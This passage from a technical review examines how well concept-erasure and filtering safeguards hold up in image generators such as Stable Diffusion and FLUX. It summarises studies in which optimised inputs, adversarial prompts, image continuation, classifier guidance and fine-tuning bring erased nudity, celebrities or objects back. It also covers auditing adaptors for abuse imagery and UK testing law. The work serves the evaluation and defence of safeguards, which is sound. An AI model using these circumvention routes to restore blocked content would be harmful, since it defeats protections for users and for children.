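Destruction is still not removal in Bogen and colleagues' sense, since the training images may continue to influence the rest of the weights.

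### What the probes recovered

Lu and colleagues edited Stable Diffusion 1.4 with seven methods. They erased ten objects, including a church, a parachute and a golf ball, and the styles of Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol. They then generated more than 100,000 images while testing the edited models with several probes, each of which measures whether a different route still leads to the concept:

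- An optimised input tests whether any text vector still produces the concept, even one that matches no real words.
- An adversarial prompt tests the same for text that a user could type.
- A continued image tests whether the edited model can finish a picture of the concept that the original model began.
- Classifier guidance tests whether the edited model can draw the concept when a separate classifier, rather than the prompt, steers it there.

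The table gives the percentage of images in which an image classifier recognised the concept. The last column gives the accuracy for unerased concepts.

| Method | Optimised input | Adversarial prompt | Continued image | Classifier guidance | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 71.2 | 26.8 | 42.7 | 45.6 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 65.9 | 21.0 | 37.8 | 47.8 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 58.2 | 7.2 | 36.5 | 33.3 | 71.7 |
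| ESD-u | 31.8 | 16.6 | – | – | 70.4 |
| Task vectors | 6.2 | 10.3 | 2.4 | 30.2 | 60.4 |
| STEREO | 6.3 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 5.8 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 6.5 | 1.1 | 3.7 | 52.2 |

With plain prompts, UCE and STEREO both seem to have erased the concept, which appeared in 4.4 per cent of UCE's images and none of STEREO's. An optimised input raised those rates to 71.2 per cent for UCE and 6.3 per cent for STEREO.

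Erasure methods rank differently when they are tested on continuing a partly generated image. RECE is almost as robust as gradient ascent, and far more robust than UCE, when tested only with adversarial prompts. But when the original model had done the first 5 of 50 denoising steps, RECE's model completed the concept in 36.5 per cent of cases, nearly as often as UCE's. RECE searches for text vectors that still lead to the concept and edits the cross-attention layers again to block them. This probably stops many text inputs from producing the concept but leaves the network able to finish an image of it that has already been started.

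Task vectors resist optimised inputs and continued images, but classifier guidance recovered the concept in 30.2 per cent of images. Even STEREO's figure rose to 20.3 per cent when Lu and colleagues combined classifier guidance with extra random noise. A developer who uses only one probe can therefore easily overestimate how thoroughly an edit has removed a concept.

A probe might also supply the concept itself instead of finding it in the model. An optimised vector can carry information about churches, the start of a picture comes from a model that can draw them, and a classifier has been trained to recognise them. The gradient ascent results suggest that this is not the main reason probes recover erased concepts, because the same probes recovered almost nothing from models erased with that method. However, those models were also worse at drawing everything else, which would lower their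 scores whether or not the concept was gone.

Another probe, in which the edited models filled in the masked middle of a picture, is much less informative. The classifier recognised the concept in 62 to 69 per cent of the results for all six methods with published figures, including gradient ascent, but it may often have done so from the part of the object that was still visible.

Whether an erased concept reappears also depends on the sampler. With the standard sampler, which adds no random noise during generation, models edited with UCE or either version of ESD rarely drew the erased concept. With the same prompts but common samplers that do add noise, the concept appeared in 13 to 21 per cent of images. A developer should therefore test an edit with every sampler users are likely to choose.

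Lu and colleagues conclude that most erasure methods rely on avoidance. Their evidence is strong for UCE and ESD-x, where every recovery method they tried brought the concept back. It is less clear for task vectors and STEREO, which don't fit neatly into either avoidance or removal. The study covers only objects and styles in one old model, so it does not show how well these methods remove broader concepts, such as violence.

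*Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2025) suggests that fully erasing a concept may be intractable. For every picture of an erased concept they tested, the researchers found many starting points in the latent space from which the edited model produced that concept. The edited models can therefore still produce such pictures, but this is weaker evidence of how likely they are to do so, because a starting point chosen to match a particular picture may already contain much of that picture's information.

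### Damage to other abilities

The methods that best resisted the probes also did the most harm to unrelated concepts. UCE, RECE and both versions of ESD kept accuracy on unrelated concepts above 70 per cent, but an optimised input recovered the erased concept in at least 31 per cent of images. Task vectors, STEREO and gradient ascent resisted the probes much better, but their accuracy on unrelated concepts was only 52 to 60 per cent.

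*Erasure or Erosion?* (Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues, 2026) looked for subtler damage by testing whether models could still combine objects and properties correctly, for instance by drawing "a green banana and a brown dog" without mixing up the colours. It compared 16 methods for removing nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4, including SAFREE, which does not change the model's weights.

To measure erasure, they used 200 prompts that led to nudity in the original model. They also rewrote these prompts without the nudity, turning "a naked man" into "a man", and measured how well the pictures matched the new text. For compositional skill, they used the benchmark T2I-CompBench++, which covers colours, shapes, textures, positions and numbers. The table shows a selection of methods, with changes relative to the original model:

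| Method | Nudity erased | Compositional skill | Match with rewritten prompts | FID (original: 17.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPM | 59.0% | +0.4% | −2.9% | 18.0 |
| UCE | 93.5% | +1.2% | −1.8% | 18.2 |
| ACE | 99.5% | 0.0% | −14.7% | 18.3 |
| ResAlign-u | 100% | −2.8% | −11.4% | 18.5 |
| ESD | 93.0% | −10.5% | −9.2% | 18.0 |
| MACE | 89.5% | −16.6% | −36.6% | 18.8 |
| AdvUnlearn | 100% | −36.6% | −64.5% | 18.5 |
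| SalUn | 100% | −48.2% | −74.4% | 23.0 |
| EraseDiff | 100% | −83.7% | −92.7% | 73.1 |

Komaei Koma and colleagues describe a consistent trade-off between erasure and compositional skill, but it holds mainly at the extremes. EraseDiff removed all nudity and almost everything else, while SPM did little damage but missed 41 per cent of the nudity. Among the methods in between, MACE erased less than UCE and did far more harm. ACE and ResAlign-u, a version of ResAlign designed to preserve the model's usefulness, removed practically all nudity with little or no loss of compositional skill.

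ACE and ResAlign-u did perform worse on prompts closer to the erased concept. Their pictures matched the rewritten prompts 11 to 15 per cent less well, compared with about 2 per cent for UCE. A user might notice the edit when asking for a clothed man, but would hardly notice it when asking for a banana and a dog. The erasure test also used ordinary prompts, so it does not show whether ACE and ResAlign-u remove the model's ability to generate nudity or just make the model avoid it.

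Much of this damage did not show up in FID, the usual quality measure. AdvUnlearn's FID rose only from 17.9 to 18.5, even though the model lost more than a third of its compositional skill. Single-object tests would not have revealed the damage either. On GenEval, the AdvUnlearn model drew single objects correctly 93 per cent of the time, as often as the original, but its success with two objects fell from 35 to 20 per cent. A developer should therefore test an edited model on prompts with several objects, as well as on the harmless concepts closest to the erased one.

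*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) introduces a benchmark that tests whether erasing a concept damages related ones, and whether the model still draws the concept when the prompt names a broader or narrower category. It also measures attribute leakage, where a property in the prompt ends up on the wrong object. If a developer has erased cars, for example, a prompt for a red car beside a bench might produce a red bench. The researchers found all three problems in existing methods.

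How much damage to related concepts is acceptable depends partly on what the developer wants to erase. Edvard Munch's paintings resemble Van Gogh's in some ways, and Lu and colleagues point out that even with an ideal method, someone would still have to decide whether erasing one painter's style should also erase the other's.

### Return after ordinary fine-tuning

Erased concepts can also come back by accident, which Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) call concept resurgence in *Unstable Unlearning*. They erased concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then fine-tuned the edited models on randomly chosen pictures from the same domain, leaving out the erased concepts. For instance, after erasing 100 celebrities, they fine-tuned on pictures of other celebrities.

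The table shows how often, in per cent, the unwanted content appeared before and after this fine-tuning. The objects were cars, ships and birds, and the unsafe content was self-harm, hate, violence and harassment.

| Method | Celebrities | Objects | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4 → 95.0 | 19.2 → 99.0 | 54.7 → 84.0 |
| EraseDiff | 0.0 → 69.3 | 0.2 → 99.5 | 31.7 → 87.6 |
| Scissorhands | 7.5 → 89.3 | 39.9 → 99.9 | 40.3 → 84.8 |
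| MACE | 4.2 → 39.1 | 4.5 → 3.3 | 27.5 → 31.9 |
| UCE | 0.1 → 0.4 | 2.3 → 3.0 | 64.9 → 67.0 |

Fine-tuning almost completely reversed some of the edits but barely changed UCE's. That stability is of little use for unsafe content, because 65 per cent of the pictures were already unsafe before fine-tuning. But UCE's edits for celebrities and objects were effective and stable.

This is surprising, because UCE was one of the easiest methods to get around in Lu and colleagues' tests. Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest that it holds up well because it directly redirects the concept's name in the cross-attention layers. Fine-tuning on pictures of other people would then have little effect on what that name means. An edit can therefore survive fine-tuning even if the model only avoids the concept. Heavy damage to a model's other abilities doesn't prove that a concept is gone either. EraseDiff did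 the most damage to compositional skill in the nudity study, yet the celebrities and objects it had erased came back.

In some cases, the erased concept reappeared when the prompt didn't ask for it. For example, after cars were erased from a model but aeroplanes were kept, it sometimes drew a car when the prompt asked for an aeroplane. This happened with ESD, UCE, MACE and SDD in at least one of the object tests. It is especially worrying for nudity or violence, because an ordinary user could get such a picture from a harmless prompt.

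Suriyakumar and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation, based on a simplified, linear model. They represent the erased concept by a set of directions C, and the changes that fine-tuning pushes for by another set S. If the erasure was complete, they show that the part of the gradient that lies in C has a size of at least

2 · √(1 − αₜ) · √γ

where 1 − αₜ is the share of noise in the training picture and γ measures the overlap between S and C. They conclude that any overlap brings back some of the concept. But γ is the smallest overlap of any direction in S, so a single direction unrelated to the concept makes it zero, and the bound then guarantees nothing. The experiments are much better evidence than this proof.

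The fine-tuning pictures in these experiments were also somewhat related to the erased concept, since pictures of other celebrities still teach a model about famous faces. In *Erased but Recoverable*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) erased guns and then fine-tuned the models on four photographs of a dog. In their basic test, the rate at which guns appeared rose from 2 to 24 per cent for ESD and from 8 to 10 per cent for UCE. The effect is smaller than for celebrities, but it shows that an erased concept can return even when the fine-tuning pictures don't resemble it.

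Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025), in *SPQR*, tested 11 methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with larger sets of harmless data. They score robustness as

R = 1 / (1 + e^Δ)

where Δ is the change in the model's harmfulness after fine-tuning. A score of 0.5 means no change, and a lower one means that the model has become less safe. After fine-tuning on everyday captioned photographs, RECE scored 0.98 and UCE 0.94, while STEREO scored 0.38 and AdvUnlearn 0.16. Both of the weaker methods train against adversarial inputs, so resistance to such inputs does not guarantee resistance to fine-tuning.

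Alam and colleagues' scores suggest a milder effect than the general collapse of safety they describe. In this test, 7 of the 11 methods scored above 0.5, which means fine-tuning made those models slightly safer. Their definition of safety implies that they measure harmfulness in per cent, in which case AdvUnlearn's score would correspond to a rise in harmfulness of only 1.7 percentage points. The results were worse after fine-tuning on captions in Arabic, Spanish, French and Hindi, where 6 of the 11 methods averaged below 0.5. With adversarial prompts, ESD's score fell to 0.02, which would correspond to a rise in harmfulness of about 4 percentage points.

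The kind of fine-tuning also matters. When Alam and colleagues trained only small LoRA modules, STEREO's score rose from 0.38 to 0.92, although AdvUnlearn's fell further, to 0.09. Image quality improved after full fine-tuning for all 11 methods, so a developer who checks only quality might miss a loss of safety.

*Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) cites an earlier study by George and colleagues in which fine-tuning on arbitrary concepts revived erased content for every erasure method they examined. *Safety Alignment Backfires* (2024) warns that users who customise a model for harmless purposes are often unaware of this risk. It adds that closed models can also be affected if the company lets customers fine-tune them.

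Deliberate retraining restores erased concepts even more effectively. In *Erased or Dormant?*, Liu and Zhang (2025) needed only minutes of retraining to raise the average recognition rate of ten objects erased with ESD from 0.5 per cent to 77 per cent, slightly above the original model's rate. This alone does not prove that the objects were still in the weights, because fine-tuning can also teach a model something it has never seen, as Creţu and colleagues' Pokémon test showed.

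### Better resistance and the value of partial erasure

Some newer methods hold up better because their developers designed them for these tests. ResAlign simulates later fine-tuning while it erases the concept. In Li and colleagues' test with the dog photographs, its rate for guns rose only from 4 to 8 per cent. Li and colleagues also observed that ordinary fine-tuning leaves some attention heads, the parallel units within an attention layer, almost unchanged. Their own method, SHACE, keeps the 30 most stable heads fixed during erasure and puts the edit into the remaining weights. With SHACE, the rate rose from 0 to 6 per cent, compared with 0 to 34 per cent when they protected no heads.

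The choice of heads may matter less than Li and colleagues suggest. Protecting 30 random heads, or even the 30 least stable ones, left the rate at 4 per cent after fine-tuning. Protecting the stable heads had a clear advantage only against adversarial prompts, which succeeded 16 per cent of the time after fine-tuning, compared with 42 per cent with random heads protected and 38 per cent with the least stable.

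*VisualErase* (2026) targets the visual routes to a concept as well as its name. After its developers used it to erase Van Gogh's style, a visual probe never recovered the style. The same probe recovered it in 46 per cent of cases with STEREO and in 60 to 74 per cent with the other methods tested. The result is promising, but VisualErase's developers chose the probe themselves. STEREO also did well in its own developers' tests, and in most of Lu and colleagues', before this probe exposed a weakness. Li and colleagues acknowledge that no weight edit, including SHACE, has a general guarantee against someone who deliberately retrains the model on the erased concept.

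An edit can be useful without such a guarantee. Most of the probes require access to the model's weights or its sampling procedure, which users of a closed model do not have. For these users, how often the model draws the concept under ordinary and adversarial prompts matters more than what the weights still encode. For example, an unedited model might draw an object in 75 per cent of attempts, and an edit might reduce this to UCE's 4.4 per cent. If the attempts are independent, a user repeating plain prompts would then need 67 attempts, instead of 3, for a 95 per cent chance of getting the object. Adversarial prompts succeeded in 26.8 per cent of cases with UCE, and at that rate the user would need 10 attempts.

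Someone determined to restore an erased concept in an open-weight model can probably do so with some time and skill. Erasure can still help the many people who download a model for ordinary purposes and would rather not get nude pictures by accident. Despite the weaknesses they found, Suriyakumar and colleagues consider concept erasure a valuable tool for developers. Developers who fine-tune an edited model can also test it again and repeat the edit if necessary.

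## What can be proved about a safeguard and what can only be tested

Retesting an edited model can reveal that a concept has come back, but it cannot prove that the concept is gone. Whether a proof is possible depends on what the developer claims. A developer might claim that certain training examples had no influence on the model's weights, that the model will not produce a certain kind of image, or that the safeguard will still work after someone modifies the model.

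The table shows which of these claims a developer can prove or test. "Testable" means the developer can measure how often the safeguard fails under stated conditions, such as a set of prompts or a fine-tuning method. "False" means the safeguard cannot support the claim.

| Safeguard | Examples had no influence | Model will not produce this kind of image | Safeguard survives modification |
|---|---|---|---|
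| Filtering before training | Provable for the removed files | Testable | Testable |
| Deduplicating, recaptioning or reweighting | False, because the images or copies of them stay in the data | Testable | Testable |
| Editing the weights | Neither provable nor testable for large models | Testable | Testable |
| Steering during generation | False, because the weights stay the same | Testable | False if users can switch it off |
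| Filtering prompts and outputs | False, because the weights stay the same | Testable for the service as a whole | False if users can leave it out |

### Proving that an example had no influence

If a developer trains a model from random starting weights and a picture is not in the training data, the picture cannot have influenced the weights directly. This follows from how training works and needs no experiment. The picture could still have influenced the model indirectly if a frozen text encoder was trained on it, if an older model trained on it made some of the synthetic images, or if a near-duplicate remains in the dataset. Black Forest Labs trained FLUX 3 on pictures generated by earlier FLUX models, so to prove that a photograph had no influence on FLUX 3, the company would also have to show that those earlier models were never trained on it.

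The proof also covers only the files that the developer removed, not any that a filter missed. Outsiders have to trust the developer's records because they cannot recover the list of training images from the finished weights.

### Exact and approximate unlearning

Deleting a picture after training is harder. Exact unlearning means producing a model with the same probability distribution as one retrained without the picture. The definition uses a distribution because training is random, and two runs on the same data give different weights.

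Developers usually avoid full retraining by splitting the data in advance. Suppose a developer divides a dataset into ten parts and trains a separate model on each. To delete a picture, the developer retrains only the model trained on it, which takes about a tenth of the computation. This works well for classifiers, because ten classifiers can vote on a label, but the outputs of ten image generators can't easily be combined in this way, and each generator has learned from only a tenth of the data. The method also saves no computation when the developer wants to delete a whole concept, because its pictures are probably spread over all ten parts.

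Approximate unlearning requires only that the result be hard to tell apart from a retrained model. For every set S of possible models,

P(unlearned model is in S) ≤ e^ε · P(retrained model is in S) + δ

and the same must hold with the two models swapped. If ε and δ are both zero, the unlearning is exact. With ε = 0.1, any outcome is at most about 11 per cent more likely after unlearning than after retraining, apart from the small allowance δ.

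A typical method for removing a picture's influence from a trained model estimates how the weights would have differed without the picture, shifts them by that amount, and adds random noise to hide the remaining error. To prove that this works, the developer has to know how large that error can be. The proofs usually assume that the loss has a single lowest point, as it does for simple classifiers. A denoising network's loss has many low points, and retraining could end at a different one. The estimate also uses a matrix with one entry for every pair of weights, or about 740 quadrillion entries for the 860 million weights in Stable Diffusion 1.5. Developers can use a rougher estimate, but then the proof no longer applies.

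Differential privacy gives a similar guarantee in advance. The developer adds noise during training so that the finished model would have been almost as likely without any one example, with the two probabilities differing by at most a factor of e^ε. The guarantee is weaker for groups, because ε for m examples is m times as large. If ε is 0.1 for one picture, it is 100 for a thousand pictures, and a bound of e^100 is too loose to be useful. Differential privacy can therefore protect a single photograph, but it cannot show that a model learned nothing from thousands of pictures of nudity.

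Concept erasure has no such proof. *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026) describes these methods as steering the weights towards those of a model that never trained on the harmful concept. Nothing guarantees that the weights get there, and tests cannot settle whether they have. If a model reproduces a training picture almost exactly, the picture clearly influenced it, but a model that never does so may still have learned from it.

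### A formal bound on copying

There is one well-known attempt to prove something about a model's outputs. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, proposed near access-freeness, which compares a model with a "safe" model trained without access to a given protected work. Let p(y | x) be the probability that the model generates picture y for prompt x, and let safe_C(y | x) be the same probability for a model that had no access to the work C. In its strictest form, the definition requires that for every protected work, prompt and picture,

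log₂(p(y | x) / safe_C(y | x)) ≤ k

Adding up the probabilities of all pictures that are substantially similar to C gives

P(copy of C) ≤ 2^k · P(copy of C by the safe model)

If k is 10, the model is at most 1,024 times as likely as the safe model to copy the work. The safe model can copy the work only by coincidence. If that happens once in a billion pictures, the model will copy the work at most about once in a million.

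The bound applies to outputs, so it concerns suppression rather than removal. A model could store every training picture in its weights and still meet the definition, as long as it never generated them. The bound also protects individual works, not styles, because copyright does not cover styles. It does not help against nudity or abuse imagery, since a model trained without one particular nude photograph can still generate nudity easily.

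Vyas and colleagues also show how to build such a model. The developer splits the data so that each protected work is in only one half, and trains a model on each half. The combined model takes the smaller of the two models' probabilities for each picture, then scales these probabilities up so that they add to 1. Suppose the first model draws protected picture A half the time, the second draws protected picture B half the time, and the two otherwise behave identically. Neither can draw the other's protected picture, so the smaller probability is zero for both A and B, and the combined model never draws either. Every other picture becomes twice as likely as it was under either original model, so k is 1.

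A safeguard that splits the training data into halves requires every near-duplicate of a protected work to be in the same half as the work. Calculating the probability of every possible picture is also impractical for large models. Vyas and colleagues therefore offer a version that generates a picture with an ordinary model and rejects it if a safe model would have been much less likely to produce it.

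### How copying can still occur

A model can meet the definition and still copy. Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, proves this in two ways. The first uses a prompt that describes a work's ideas, which copyright does not protect, without repeating its protected expression. Suppose that, given this prompt, the first model always draws picture A and the second draws it with probability one in a billion. The smaller of the two probabilities is one in a billion for A and zero for every other picture, so after scaling, the combined model always draws A. The construction of Vyas and colleagues allows k to vary with the prompt, and here k is about 30. The bound is then 2^30 times one in a billion, or roughly 1, so it allows the model to copy every time.

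A small, fixed k for all prompts does not solve the problem, because the bound covers one prompt at a time and each output can reveal up to k bits of the training data. Cohen constructs a model that meets the definition for any chosen k, yet lets a user reconstruct the whole dataset with enough prompts.

Both proofs use training methods that Cohen designed to fail, so they do not show that ordinary image models would copy in this way. Cohen accepts that near access-freeness may still be useful in many natural settings, but also cites some experimental evidence against it. Cohen reports that Li, Shen and Kawaguchi reliably obtained infringing outputs from a protected model, although their version of the protection differed from the original. Legal scholars have objected that it is no defence to say that one would have copied the work from somewhere else anyway.

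Cohen proposes a different guarantee, which protects users who would be unlikely to copy a work if the model had never had access to it. Differentially private training provides this if no more than one training example derives from any protected work. The chance of copying is then at most about

e^ε · β · N

where β is the user's chance of copying with a model that had no access to the work, and N is the number of protected works behind the dataset. With ε = 5 and N = 200,000, the multiplier is about 30 million. If β is one in a billion, the bound is 3 per cent. If β is one in a million, the bound exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. Cohen conjectures that a careful user could achieve either value, and calls the result mostly of theoretical interest.

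### How many attempts an attacker needs

For most unwanted images, no formal bound exists. Creţu and colleagues explain that current theory cannot prove that a model will never produce an abuse image, whatever the prompt. Testing every possibility is also impossible. In Stable Diffusion, the starting noise alone consists of 16,384 numbers. Even if each could take only two values, there would be more than 10^4,900 combinations for every prompt.

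Creţu and colleagues therefore measure how difficult it is to succeed. They describe an attack as a game in which the attacker may first adapt the model, then draws a prompt and some starting noise from a chosen strategy, and wins if the resulting picture has the desired properties. If each attempt succeeds with probability r, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. The number of attempts needed for a chance of at least α is the smallest whole number n for which

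n ≥ ln(1 − α) / ln(1 − r)

To have a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, an attacker needs 299 attempts if r, the success rate per attempt, is 1 per cent, and 2,995 if it is 0.1 per cent. At five seconds per picture, those attempts take about 25 minutes and just over four hours respectively. A safeguard that stops 999 out of 1,000 attempts may therefore delay a determined person by only a few hours, unless the service detects the failed attempts and blocks the account.

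The developer can also start from the delay it wants. Creţu and colleagues give 20 years as an example. At five seconds per picture, 20 years allows about 126 million attempts, so r would have to be below about one in 42 million. The calculation applies to one strategy, and an attacker who learns from failures or runs many machines at once will succeed sooner.

### What a test with no unsafe images shows

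The same formula gives an upper limit on the rate of unsafe pictures when a test finds none. If the true rate is r, the probability that a developer generates n pictures and none is unsafe is (1 − r)ⁿ. That probability falls below 5 per cent once r exceeds roughly 3/n, so a developer who finds no unsafe pictures can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is no higher than this. After 1,000 safe pictures, the limit is 0.3 per cent. After 10,000, it is 0.03 per cent, which would still allow 3,000 unsafe pictures a day on a service that generates 10 million a day.

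To show that an attack would take a certain number of attempts, a tester therefore has to make about that many. To demonstrate the 20-year delay, the tester would have to generate about 126 million pictures, and all of them would have to be safe.

The limit holds only for the kind of prompts the developer sampled. A test with everyday captions gives no limit for adversarial prompts, and a test with last year's adversarial prompts gives none for new ones. Generating many pictures from few prompts also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. If a developer makes 100 pictures from each of 100 prompts, the limit of 0.03 per cent applies only to those prompts, and as many as 3 per cent of other prompts could still regularly produce unsafe pictures.

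The upper limit on the rate of unsafe pictures rises further if the judge misses some of them. If a classifier detects only 60 per cent of unsafe pictures, a test of n pictures with no flags limits the rate to 3/(0.6n), or 5/n.

### Testing a modified model

Nobody can prove that a safeguard survives every modification, because someone with enough data and computing power could replace all the weights. A useful claim has to include how much effort the modification takes. For open-weight models, Creţu and colleagues suggest that restoring an unwanted ability should take about as much work as training a model from scratch. Existing methods of adapting a model take less than an hour on a processor that is cheap to rent.

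Creţu and colleagues' Pokémon test showed that even perfect filtering does not stop a user from teaching the model a new concept. Developers can test an edited model against particular kinds of fine-tuning, but a single successful attempt would refute a general claim of robustness.

### When the test itself is illegal

All these measurements require someone to generate pictures and check them, which is usually a crime when the pictures are child sexual abuse material. In the United States and several other jurisdictions, even an unsuccessful attempt to generate it is illegal, whatever the tester's intention, according to Suriyakumar and colleagues. Developers there cannot measure r for the images they most want to prevent. They have to use stand-ins, such as the children wearing glasses in the filtering study, or test for adult nudity and for children separately. Neither approach shows how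 readily the model combines nudity with children.

Suriyakumar and colleagues at MIT, Boston University and Thorn developed a way to audit some models without generating pictures. It examines the LoRA adaptors that people share online to specialise a model. Hosting platforms need to know whether someone has trained an adaptor on abuse images.

In Gaussian probing, the auditor attaches the adaptor to its base model and runs the denoising steps on random Gaussian noise without a prompt. A program records the activations in selected layers, without decoding the result into an image. It averages these activations over all the steps and many noise samples to produce the adaptor's signature. A simple classifier then compares this signature with those of known adaptors.

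Gaussian probing relies on fine-tuning on one kind of picture shifting the model's activations even when the input is noise. A classifier can instead use the adaptor's weights directly, but these reveal details that have little to do with content. On the sharing site CivitAI, adaptors for adult content tended to have larger weight changes than harmless ones. After every layer was rescaled to the same size, the weight-based classifier's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random adult adaptor above a random harmless one, fell from 0.92 to 0.83. The AUROC for Gaussian probing rose from 0.92 to 0.94.

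The researchers then tested adaptors specialised for abuse imagery, accessing them through authorised organisations and handling none of the images. Gaussian probing identified all 18 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, all 34 for SDXL and all 74 for FLUX.1 [dev]. WebWire's *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*, a press release from July 2026, calls this 100 per cent accuracy. But the samples are small and, by the same reasoning as for a test with no unsafe images, the method could still miss up to 15 per cent of such adaptors for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 8 per cent for SDXL and 4 per cent for FLUX.1 [dev].

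"Accuracy" also leaves out false alarms. For FLUX.1 [dev], the classifier wrongly flagged 4.2 per cent of the harmless adaptors. If a platform screened 100,000 harmless adaptors and 100 illegal ones, it would get about 4,200 false alarms, and only about one flag in 43 would be correct. The platform would still have far fewer adaptors to investigate than the original 100,100. The researchers present the results as evidence that the groups can be separated, not as a claim of near-perfect detection in practice.

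The audit detects adaptors trained directly on abuse imagery. It does not show whether a base model can combine children and sexual content by itself, or what happens when a user combines several harmless-looking adaptors. In the press release, Suriyakumar says that platforms can now test whether a model is capable of generating this material, which is a broader claim than the experiments support. For legal reasons, the researchers did not optimise the noise to make detection easier. Doing so might have produced inputs that generate abuse images, and searching for such inputs could count as intent.

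### Authorised testing in the United Kingdom

In November 2025, a Home Office minister wrote that existing UK law either blocked companies from testing whether AI models could produce child abuse imagery, extreme pornography or non-consensual intimate images, or exposed them to significant legal risk for doing so (Hanson, 2025, *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*). Developers therefore could not tell when their safeguards failed. The government proposed a legal defence for people whom the Secretary of State authorises to run these tests. It would cover all three kinds of material throughout the UK.

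The defence became part of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which received Royal Assent on 29 April. The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) describes the defence as a delegated power, so the Secretary of State must make regulations before anyone can rely on it to start testing. Only some parts of the Act came into force on 29 June, according to the law firm DWF's article *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026).

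The Act also creates an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying a program designed to create child abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. In August 2026, the official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) still listed this offence as not in force. The offence has defences for preventing or investigating crime, for the intelligence agencies and for Ofcom, the communications regulator. These defences cover only the program. Creating the images falls under older laws, so a company that wants to measure how often its model produces them still needs the separate testing defence. A developer based in the United States would also still be bound by American law when testing there.

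## How developers and deployers choose between safeguards

A developer about to train a model can use any safeguard, but a firm that downloads a finished model cannot change its pre-training data. The choice also depends on who will control the weights, whether the unwanted material is illegal, and how much the developer can spend.

### What decides the choice

Timing rules out the most options. Filtering the pre-training data helps only if the developer trains a model afterwards.

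On a closed service, the developer can rely on filters and guidance because users cannot switch them off. With an open-weight model, only safeguards built into the weights, through filtered data or later fine-tuning, reach every user. Some models fall in between, such as those Black Forest Labs licenses to companies to fine-tune and run on their own hardware (*Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image*, 2026). The developer knows these customers and can hold them to a contract, but it no longer runs the filters itself.

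Possessing CSAM is a crime in most of the world, as Rodriguez and colleagues point out. A developer therefore has to keep it out of the training data even if removing it hardly changes what the model generates. With lawful nudity, only the outputs matter, and a developer might keep such pictures in the training data because they help the model draw bodies correctly. Copyrighted characters are harder to classify because the right to train on them can depend on a licence and on the country.

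A classifier can find nudity from the picture alone, but it often needs outside facts to tell whether a picture is hateful or non-consensual. In OpenAI's September 2026 test, the better of the two new models let an unsafe image through for 0.5 per cent of sexual prompts and for 2.9 per cent of prompts about violent and non-violent wrongdoing. The two sets of prompts may not have been equally hard, so the difference is only weak evidence that context makes filtering harder. When a user uploads a photograph, OpenAI now examines it together with the requested edit, because each may look harmless on its own.

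A filter is the best place for a rule that changes often. For new or changing harms, OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends classifiers that take a written policy as input. It also recommends them when a developer has too few examples to train an ordinary classifier. A permanent rule, such as the ban on abuse imagery, is worth the expense of building into the model's weights as well.

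Developers also differ in how much loss of quality they can accept. A furniture shop loses little if its model draws people badly, but a children's book publisher could not use a model that draws playgrounds badly. A hosted service can set different limits for different customers. According to Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [dev]* model card, for instance, developers who use the company's hosted models can adjust its gore filter.

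### What the safeguards cost

*Asuka-FM* (2026), a paper on cheaper ways to train image models, estimates that training FLUX.1 [dev] took more than 100,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour). The paper puts the cost at over $175,000, but at its own price of $2.89 per hour for this type of processor, it would be at least $289,000.

Every row in the table uses that price so that the rows can be compared, although the researchers used several types of processor. The fine-tuning figure comes from *Draw and Tell* (2026) and the reinforcement learning figures come from *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026). Neither paper is about safety, but the computation is similar. The editing times come from the SPEED comparison, in which researchers erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4.

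| Work | Example | GPU time | Cost at $2.89 an hour | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch | FLUX.1 [dev], 12 billion parameters | Over 100,000 hours | Over $289,000 | *Asuka-FM* |
| Filtering for children | 34.3 million images | 1,728 hours | $5,000 | Creţu and colleagues |
| Filtering for nine kinds of harm | 7.9 million images | About 370 hours | $1,070 | Friedrich and colleagues |
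| Reinforcement learning | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | About 90 to 2,000 hours | $260 to $5,800 | *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* |
| Fine-tuning | Stable Diffusion 3.5, 1,000 steps | 7.3 hours | $21 | *Draw and Tell* |
| Closed-form editing | UCE or SPEED, 100 celebrities | 2 to 5 seconds | Under 1 cent | SPEED comparison |

These figures leave out staff, human labelling and failed attempts. Closed-form editing, which solves for the new weights directly, costs far less than testing the edited model.

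Filtering takes more compute than the table suggests, because commercial datasets are much larger. Both filtering studies needed roughly 50 GPU-hours per million images. At that rate, a billion images would take about 50,000 GPU-hours, half the minimum for training FLUX.1 [dev]. A developer can reduce this by running a small classifier on everything and a large one only on uncertain cases, and it can reuse the labels for later models. More accurate detection can be slower and more expensive. The best method that Creţu and colleagues found for LAION-Face uses paid online services, and they estimated that processing the 34.3 million images would cost $23,400 and take 11,920 days.

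Safeguards that act during generation need little or no training, but some of them make every picture slower. In *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, one picture took 1.75 seconds. A safeguard that doubled this time would add 2,000 GPU-hours over about 4.1 million pictures. A firm that generates 1,000 pictures a day would take 11 years to make that many. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people create 4 billion images a week with the company's products, and a service of that size would take about ten minutes. A large service therefore has a strong financial reason to train a safeguard into the model, while a small one can often afford the extra computing time for each picture.

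### FLUX.2, a family of open-weight models

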